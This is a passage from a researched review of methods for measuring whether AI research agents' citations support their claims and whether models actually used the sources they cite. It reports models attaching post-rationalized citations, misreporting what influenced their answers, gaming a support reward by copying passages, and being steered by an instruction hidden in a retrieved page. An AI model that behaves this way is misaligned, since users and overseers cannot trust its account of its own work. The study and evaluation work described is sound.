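| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For each of the 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that the paper calls frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. A page's relevance is therefore weak evidence that it supports the claim. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest relevance score, but more than half of its citations did not support the facts they were cited for.

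Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more do so less accurately because they have to combine more sources. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, with the largest number of cited statements and the lowest support of any frontier model. But it is also a small model, and a comparison across companies can't separate the effect of the number of citations from the effects of other differences between their models.

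### Searching more and supporting less

To test the idea more directly, Onweller and colleagues changed only the maximum number of tool calls that two models could make. Tool calls are actions such as running a search or opening a page. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
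| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, the scores for working links and relevant pages never fell below 92%. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's figure for the average drop, "approximately 42%", is the average of these two falls and is also in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial support score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

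Both models' scores fell as the number of calls increased, but most of GPT-5.4's decline occurred in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 lost 9 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.

### How far to trust these figures

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. Each model probably answered about 30 questions, not 130, because every success rate matches a whole number of successes out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives 83.3% or 96.7%. If so, Pixtral Large's score comes from only five reports.

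The search experiment may have used even less data. GPT-5.4's score of 78.6% at two calls would match 11 supported citations out of 14, and Claude Opus 4.6's 80% could be four out of five. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 is about 52% to 92%. Even with so few citations, GPT-5.4's fall to 17% is too large to be chance, but Claude Opus 4.6's 22-point fall could be.

One unnamed judge model produced all of the support scores. Leung and colleagues gave eight judge models the same kind of task, using a report in which they had altered about 60% of the claims. The judges rejected most of the altered claims, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. If the unnamed judge rejected 30% of good citations and accepted 5% of bad ones, GPT-5.4's support score of 48% would correspond to a true rate of about 66%. A strict judge would lower every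 model's score, but strictness alone would not make support fall as searching increased.

The length of the source text might affect the support scores. Onweller and colleagues do not state whether the 5,000-character limit in their relevance test also applied to the judge of support. If it did, an agent that searches for longer may lose more points for facts that appear past the limit, because it may find more long documents.

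The scoring rules are also stricter than ALCE's. Each citation has to support the whole sentence alone, so two pages that support it only together both fail. In the Space Needle answer, only page A would pass, and the score would be 20% instead of ALCE's 60% precision. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was intended only for the last one, so longer reports with fewer citations per sentence would score worse.

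The gap between relevance and support is probably real despite these problems. Rasheed and colleagues mention DeepTRACE, an independent audit of deep research systems that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, close to the range for frontier models here. The exact percentages and the ranking of similar models are much less reliable.

There is less evidence on newer systems, and all the frontier models in the table now have successors. The closest later result is more favorable. *OpenBioRQ* (June 2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that nearly all of their references existed, though 15.9% of the existing ones did not support the claim. This is not clear evidence of progress, because the test was easier in not counting partial support as a failure. It was also harder, because the judge read only the title and abstract and would have missed evidence in the body of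 a paper.

### Finding the step that introduced an error

A score for the final report doesn't show a developer what to fix. Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. An error can arise at any step and remain in the final report.

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for tracing such errors. It tests a sentence only against the inputs of the agent that wrote it, and assumes those inputs are correct. The method first extracts the supporting spans from the inputs, as described earlier, then goes through four yes-or-no questions in order, stopping at the first "no".

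| Question | Error if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs support the sentence? | Hallucination | A researcher describes a feature of Google's cloud software, with command-line options that do not appear in the documentation it cites. |
| Do they still support it without the inputs that have no citation? | Reliance on uncited input | An orchestrator repeats a point from a researcher's note that named no source. |
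| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | An orchestrator paraphrases a note about a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter and drops the link. |
| Do the inputs that share its citations support it? | Insufficient citations | A researcher cites a press release for a $1 billion investment, but takes a percentage in the same sentence from another page. |

To trace an error in the final report, the method first applies the questions to the orchestrator's sentence. If the sentence fails any of them, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise, it follows the supporting spans back to the agent that wrote them and applies the questions again.

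The cloud software example shows why this is necessary. The orchestrator turned the researcher's invented procedure into a vaguer sentence and kept the citation to the real documentation. That sentence was faithful to the researcher's note, so only a test of the researcher could reveal the problem. Human annotators chose the same supporting spans as the method for 75% of sentences, so the method will sometimes trace a sentence to the wrong agent.

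Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions. Citations supported 59% of the sentences that needed them in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% in those from MS-Agent and 7% in those from TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, not hallucinations. In MS-Agent, almost all of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and some of these cited internal notes that a reader could not open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every step, 95% of errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

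These shares make the orchestrator look worse than it is. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output directly, 31% of the AI-Q orchestrator's sentences had errors, compared with 71% of the researcher's. But all of the orchestrator's bad sentences reach the report, while many of the researcher's do not. The tracing rule also assigns each error to the last agent that made a mistake, so when both agents mishandle the same claim, the error counts only against the orchestrator.

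Summarizing one page at a time was the safest step. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in only 0.9% of sentences, but AI-Q's summaries of several search results had errors in 62%. Based on this, Hirsch and colleagues tested two separate changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Citation recall rose from about 65% to 70% with each change, but the standard errors were three to four points on 50 questions, so the improvement could be chance. The instruction did appear to reduce uncited sentences, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors.

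### Retrieval failures and writing failures

A claim can be unsupported because the system never found a document containing the fact (a retrieval failure) or because it had the evidence but misstated or miscited it (a writing failure). Better search helps only with retrieval failures.

In ALCE's results on the factual questions mentioned earlier, the five passages given to ChatGPT contained 57% of the correct short answers, and ChatGPT's responses included 40%. Retrieval failed to find the other 43%, and ChatGPT left out at least another 17% that were in the passages.

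Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated the two more carefully, using a model small enough for a laptop. Each of 63 tasks asked for a brief on the subject of a recent research paper, and the paper's own reference list served as the correct set of sources. All of these sources were in the searchable collection, so a missing one had to be the fault of either the search or the model:

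$$\text{share of correct sources cited} = \text{share retrieved} \times \text{share of those retrieved that the model cited}$$

The search found 43% of the correct sources and the model cited about 92% of those, so the answers cited 40% of the correct sources overall. Nearly all of the uncited sources were ones the search had missed. Chaganti calls the 40% figure citation recall, but ALCE uses that term for a measure of whether the cited sources support the statements.

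Citation quality depended instead on how much of each retrieved source the model received. When it received only the first 400 characters, the sources supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, they supported 58%, and replacing the retrieved sources with the correct ones at that length did not change the figure. In this system, therefore, better retrieval would bring in more of the right sources, while giving the model more of each source would make its claims better supported. Chaganti tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

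Repairing the citations afterwards led to the same trade-off. In a separate test with shorter briefs, removing claims that a checker rejected raised support from 44% to 69% but lowered the share of correct sources cited from 39% to 27%.

To diagnose a single claim, a checker needs all the documents the system retrieved. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims against these documents and found that a substantial fraction were supported by a different cited page, and others by a page the system retrieved but never cited. Both are failures in writing the answer, since the system had retrieved the evidence but the citation was wrong or missing. Claims that no retrieved page supported were also less accurate.

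| Where the checker finds support | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Another cited page, or a retrieved page that the answer doesn't cite | Writing: the model attached the wrong citation or omitted the right one. |
| The cited page, but beyond the excerpt the model received | Retrieval: the system found the right page but passed on the wrong part. |
| No retrieved page, but a new search finds one | Retrieval, followed by writing: the search missed the evidence and the model made the claim anyway. |
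| No retrieved page and no page in a new search | Writing: the model probably invented or distorted the claim. |

Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported the reports' claims less often when the model searched more. They interpret this as a writing failure because the cited pages remained relevant, but a relevant page can still lack the fact that a claim needs. If another retrieved page contained that fact, the model chose the wrong citation. If none did, the search failed to find the evidence. Their tests covered only the cited pages, so the results fit either explanation.

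## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A post-rationalized citation, which a model attaches to an answer it generated from its weights, can score perfectly on citation recall and precision if the document supports the claim. This matters little to a reader who only wants to confirm the claim, but it may matter more to the deployer. If a hospital corrects a dose in its document collection, it expects the assistant's answers to change, but an assistant that answers from its weights may keep giving the old dose.

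Wallat and colleagues suspect that models find a document to cite by a shallow method, such as matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* offers evidence from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The study ran each question twice, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an unrelated one. It then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. For a question about the capital of Uganda, one important signal sat on the word "Uganda" in the question and seemed to record that the document had mentioned the same name. The signal on the answer word was not among the most decisive. The paper concludes that the decision to cite can run in parallel with writing the answer. This helps explain post-rationalization, although the study traced the signals in only one model and on simple questions. Amplifying the same parts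 of the model on harder questions that draw on several documents raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

To find out whether a model used a document, a checker has to change the input and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citation should not change. Checkers can test the first condition by removing or replacing text and the second by inserting words.

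### Deleting sentences at random

The simplest removal test, called leave-one-out, deletes one document and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many random combinations instead, usually of sentences:

1. Split the retrieved documents into *d* sentences, and save the model's original answer.
2. Delete a random subset, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. Record $v_i = 1$ if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes.
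3. Give the model the remaining text and record *f*(*v*), the probability it assigns to the original answer, word for word. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the sentences that stayed.
6. Read each sentence's weight as its importance.

The linear model is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

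The left side is the log odds of the answer because log odds, like a sum of weights, can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A weight of 3 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about 20.

ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences, and 32 runs with sentences deleted were enough to identify the two that were mainly responsible. An ordinary regression would have had more unknowns than data points. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the answer relies on, but only slowly with the total number of sentences.

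To test the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods, including one based on the model's attention weights. When a malicious instruction hidden in a retrieved page had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

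Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the method takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the answer. The method also needs the probability the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

Deleting text from the documents can give misleading results. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the documents may hardly affect the stated age. Deleting a sentence can also change what a pronoun in the next one refers to.

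### Two redundant sources and one irrelevant one

Suppose someone asks a model when a small museum opened. Pages A and B both contain the date, and page C lists ticket prices. The model didn't learn the date in training, so it answers correctly only if its input includes A or B. Let *u*(*S*) be 1 if the model outputs the correct date when its input contains the set of pages *S*, and 0 otherwise.

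Leave-one-out gives all three pages a score of 0, as if the model had ignored them. A and B both contain the date, so when either is removed, the model can still read it in the other. Removing C doesn't change the answer either.

The Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing a payoff among the members of a team, avoids this. Imagine adding the pages to an empty input one at a time, and crediting each page with the increase in *u* when it arrives. A page's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

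| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For a set *D* of *n* documents, the value of document *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{j\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

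where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in *S* arrive before *j*.

If the model could give the date from its training alone, *u* would be 1 even with no pages, and all three Shapley values would be 0. Shapley values therefore distinguish a model that needed one of two duplicate pages from one that needed neither, whereas leave-one-out gives three zeros in both cases.

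ContextCite falls in between. A simplified version, which fits the weights directly to *u* over all eight subsets without the LASSO penalty, also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the fitted model predicts that removing page A alone will lower *u* by 1/2, when *u* does not change. The problem grows with the number of duplicates. With five identical pages, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 but a fitted weight of only 1/16, which the penalty could easily reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to work less well when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few deletions and checking whether the weights predict their effects.

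### The cost of Shapley values

An exact calculation needs one run for every subset of the documents, or 2ⁿ runs for n documents. That is 32 runs for five documents, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for 20.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested methods that need less computation on questions with ten documents each. For every question, they tried removing each possible pair of documents to find the pair whose removal most reduced the probability of the original answer, and did the same for sets of five. They then counted how many of these documents each method had ranked at the top. One method, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model like ContextCite's but gives more weight to very small and very large subsets, so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values. The results below are for Mistral 7B on 100 questions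 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Method | Subsets tested | Share of top two found | Share of top five found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 57% | 61% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 73% | 68% |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 75% | 73% |
| ContextCite | 100 | 80% | 77% |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 79% | 76% |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 80% | 78% |

With 100 runs, both approximations did about as well as the exact calculation with a tenth of the computation. This fits the rule of thumb of ten runs per document in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). The paper also warns that accuracy drops substantially with few runs. For five documents or fewer, the exact calculation needs no more runs than the rule allows, so there is no reason to approximate.

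Even exact Shapley values missed a fifth of the most important documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to interactions between documents, which they examined using questions about fictional places and people that no model could have learned about. When two documents contained nearly the same information, the first in the input scored higher, and swapping them reversed the scores. When the answer required two steps, the methods undervalued the document needed for the first step. One such question was about the salary of the most popular actor on an invented planet. The model needed both the document that named the actor and the one that gave the actor's salary, but the document with the salary got much more of the credit. This may be because it contains most of the answer's wording, and so makes the answer more probable even without the other document.

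*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reduces the computation much further. The method is intended for paying publishers for the use of their pages. A judge model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. The value of a set of pages for a point is the score of its best page, so simple arithmetic gives exact Shapley values. If two pages score 0.4 and 1.0, they share the first 0.4 equally and the better page keeps the rest, for values of 0.2 and 0.8. On one set of two-step questions, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens of a full Shapley calculation and agreed closely with human labels of which pages were relevant. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well.

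However, MaxShapley doesn't rerun the model that wrote the answer. It measures how much each page supports the answer, so it would give full credit to a page the model didn't use. That may be a reasonable basis for paying publishers, but MaxShapley can't detect a post-rationalized citation.

### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

Removal tests have a more basic problem with facts that the model already knows. Deleting the document changes the answer little, because the model can answer from its weights, but it may still have used the document when it was available.

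In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead pick a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it gives the original, it answered from its weights. When they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, one model wrote that the phone was released on June 29, 1967. But when they changed the year of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the altered passages.

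Six small models were tested on 800 questions each. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the model's weights rather than the passages. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from their weights, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

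These rates depend on how false the replacement looks. For one Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the year was off by two to five years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false number but added that the source looked wrong, which the test counts as using the passages.

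The test also shows that even when a model already knows a fact, it usually takes the number from the documents, at least when they contradict what it knows. One Qwen model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those. Normally the documents agree with what the model knows, and then nobody can directly observe which it used.

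For the same reason, removal is a poor way to find answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate the two kinds of claim, and it scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, scored about 0.79. But when the researchers used such a signal to flag claims, at most 45% of the flags were correct.

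They also report that small entailment models could not separate the claims, and suggest this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That explanation does not fit this experiment, because the entailment models read edited passages that contradicted every claim from memory, and a competent judge should have rejected those claims. The result is better evidence that small judges miss wrong numbers. The explanation does apply to ordinary use, where the cited passage agrees with the claim, so a claim from memory would pass a test of support.

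### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested citations rather than answers. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another passage, and ran the model again. The added phrase alone doesn't support the claim, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as post-rationalized.

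When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document for the same statement 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence to the end of a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite, and left the original source in the input. They found the closest matching sentence in the new answer and checked whether it cited the altered passage. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with many answers),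 14.8% on HAGRID (also based on Wikipedia) and 2.9% on RAGTruth (web text).

Several differences could explain the much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted every claim, including those whose planted words did not reappear. Their prompt also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source. Command R+ could cite several passages at once, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the correct one.

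### The control that was missing

Some citations to the altered passage might have occurred without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same inputs without them and subtracted:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

The second term is zero by design for a passage that the sentence did not originally cite. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model reproduces its original answer because it always picked its most probable next token. The four percentages above therefore need no correction. When Khan and Bhuyan instead planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question, the control rate was only 0.2%.

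The control mattered a great deal for passages that the answer had already cited for a different sentence. If the scorer accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, the results look alarming until the control is added:

| Dataset | Cited with planted words | Cited without planted words | Effect (points) | Effect for the matching sentence only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84% | 100% | −16 | +13 |
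| QAMPARI | 79% | 100% | −21 | +13 |
| HAGRID | 82% | 100% | −18 | +20 |
| RAGTruth | 90% | 100% | −10 | +11 |

The raw rates of 79% to 90% show only that the model usually kept citing passages it had already cited. The control rate is 100% because the researchers selected passages that the model had already cited. Counting only citations on the matching sentence gives a real effect of 11 to 20 points, but only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for this kind of passage probably doesn't have the same flaw, because they looked for the citation on the statement itself.

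Abbas and colleagues' first results on the fact-replacement test were inflated because they had changed years in the text of passages but not in the titles. A model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for one Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### Training on correct answers does not help

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards final answers that match a reference. By teaching agents to use documents better, this training might also improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. They gave all three the same five passages and the same prompt. The table shows the share of claims whose citation moved to a previously uncited passage after words were planted in it.

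| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so it may have missed smaller improvements.

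The likely reason is that the reward does not depend on citations, so an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. However, the comparison has a weakness: the experiment did not let the agents run their own searches, as they had learned to do. This may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the original model. Agents might also cite differently when they choose their own documents.

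Rewarding support is not a simple fix either. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that when the reward is the share of sentences that a checker judges supported, a model can raise it by copying the passages. The paper instead rewards only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add information beyond the question. *SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to rewarding use of the source by training a model to prefer citations that do well in a removal test, which scores them by how the probability of the statement changes when the cited text is removed.

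Khan and Bhuyan propose a penalty for citations that follow planted words, but they have not trained a model with it. If the planted words always came at the end of a passage, as they did in the experiment, a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

### What a moved citation proves

In Khan and Bhuyan's Heath Ledger example, four planted words moved the citation to a Batman plot summary, but the answer itself may have come from either the model's training or the article about Ledger. If the model took the answer from the article and then chose a citation by matching words, the original citation was to the right source, even though the method of choosing it was unreliable.

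Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable interpretation, that citing the plot summary could count as following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the edited summary did contain words from the answer. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

The 14% rate is therefore the share of citations that moved in response to four particular words at the end of a passage, not the share that are unfaithful in ordinary use. Other words in other places might move more citations or fewer. A citation that does not move is also not proof that the model used the document. A model that knows the film could keep citing the Ledger article because it best matches the answer.

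Replacing the fact gives more direct evidence of where the answer came from. If the checker changes the actor's name throughout the passages and the model still answers "Heath Ledger", the answer very probably came from its weights. If the model gives the new name, the name came from the passages, but not necessarily from the cited one. To test one document, the checker has to change the name only there, which makes the result harder to interpret because the passages then disagree.

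### Asking the model

Current models are bad at reporting what they relied on, although asking them would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any outside information their answer depended on. The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion, but at most once in the four runs without it.

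The models' accounts of what influenced their answers had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 66%, where guessing scores 50%. Nine of the 11 models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of influential suggestions, but it also said it was influenced by 65% of those that had made no difference. The suggestions came from users rather than retrieved documents, so the exact rates may not apply to citations.

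Training can make a model more accurate about what its answers relied on. Zhou and colleagues took answers from four open models, used the removal test to correct each answer's final statement about what it had relied on, and tuned the models on their own corrected answers. This raised the balanced accuracy of the statements to between 85% and 90%. Someone still has to run the removal test, both to produce the training examples and to find out whether the tuned model's statements are accurate on a new kind of source.

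## Checking an answer against outside references

A model can take a claim from a page and cite that page accurately, and the claim can still be false because the page is wrong. To find out whether a claim is true, a checker has to consult sources that the model did not choose. After splitting the answer into claims that stand alone, as described earlier, the checker does the following for each one:

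1. Write search queries that leave out the claimed answer. A search for "Space Needle opening date" can return any date, while "Space Needle opened 1962" favors pages that agree. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, went further when they checked encyclopedia articles written by a model. They searched only for the name of each article's subject, so the article's wording could not influence the results.
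2. Open the pages, since a search-result excerpt may omit the relevant passage. Note who published each page, when, and where its information came from.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.
4. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, change the query and search again.
5. Record the verdict and the passage behind it. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted", "sources disagree" or "no evidence found".

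### FActScore and SAFE

Two methods established the automatic version of this procedure. The first comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check each fact against Wikipedia. If an answer *y* contains the set of facts $A_y$, and *C* is the trusted source, the answer's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

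or the share of its facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average over all the questions it answers. A model can therefore raise its score by declining hard questions or by writing less. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each fact is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. More than 2% of the individual verdicts could still be wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately, but it tended to accept unsupported ones, so a weaker model with more balanced errors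 gave more accurate overall scores for two of the three systems.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A model rewrites each fact so that it stands alone and discards facts that are irrelevant to the question. It then writes a query and reads the results, five times by default, before it gives a verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both methods with people who could use the whole web to check 786 facts from biographies:

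| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore rejected the claim because Wikipedia names the director on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

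Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts the Wikipedia page doesn't support. They think it beat SAFE partly because SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicate results, and the extra text could distract the judge. But biographies suit Wikipedia unusually well, so the advantage may not extend to other subjects.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500, probably because the model ran out of the facts it could reproduce most reliably. Someone with time to check only part of a long answer should probably start with the later and more obscure details.

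### "No evidence found" and "contradicted"

FActScore rejects a fact whether Wikipedia contradicts it or omits it. Min and colleagues examined 30 rejected facts from Perplexity's answers and found that seven had failed because the relevant pages did not mention them.

A model's score can depend heavily on how we count claims that can't be verified. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the claims, references supported 68.4% and contradicted 1.2%, and there was not enough evidence to judge the other 30.5%. The model scores 68% if only supported claims count as correct, but 99% if all claims that the evidence doesn't contradict are counted.

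Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error", but their evidence doesn't establish this. When a model invents a detail about an obscure person, there is usually no page that contradicts it, so even if the judge made no mistakes, the true share of false claims could be from 1% to 32%.

A "no evidence found" result also depends on where the checker looked. For an article about the annual meeting of a linguistics association, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and did not settle the other six. A wider set of websites supported five of those six. The record should list the sources searched so that others can judge whether to search further.

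### What recent benchmarks show

Web search has made short factual questions much easier. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 from memory, while models with tools scored nearly 100. Other questions remain harder even with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9 on the search portion of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

Longer answers give models more chances to make a mistake. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put 3,135 questions about politics and current events to four models with web search. They graded leniently, counting a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it.

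| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim | Quality of cited sources (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.9% | 8.9% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.1% | 24.6% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.3% | 41.1% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.6% | 42.9% | 73.7 |

Reputable citations don't reliably indicate that an answer is accurate. Claude cited the best sources, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. GPT-5.5 cited weaker sources and made far fewer false claims.

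The judge was built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which makes GPT-5.5's lead less certain. A judge prone to the same factual errors as the model it grades may accept them. Experts also found these claims hard to judge. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the rule.

Claims in research reports need a different kind of search because the evidence is often deep inside a paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 621 claims from reports in five academic fields. SAFE, which reads only search-result excerpts, judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and recognized only 41% of the supported ones. Such methods often reject a claim when their search fails to find the evidence.

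Huang and colleagues' own system reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. It then asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. It was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of five reduced the cost to $0.30 per claim but lowered accuracy to 77.9%. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels while reviewing the system's verdicts.

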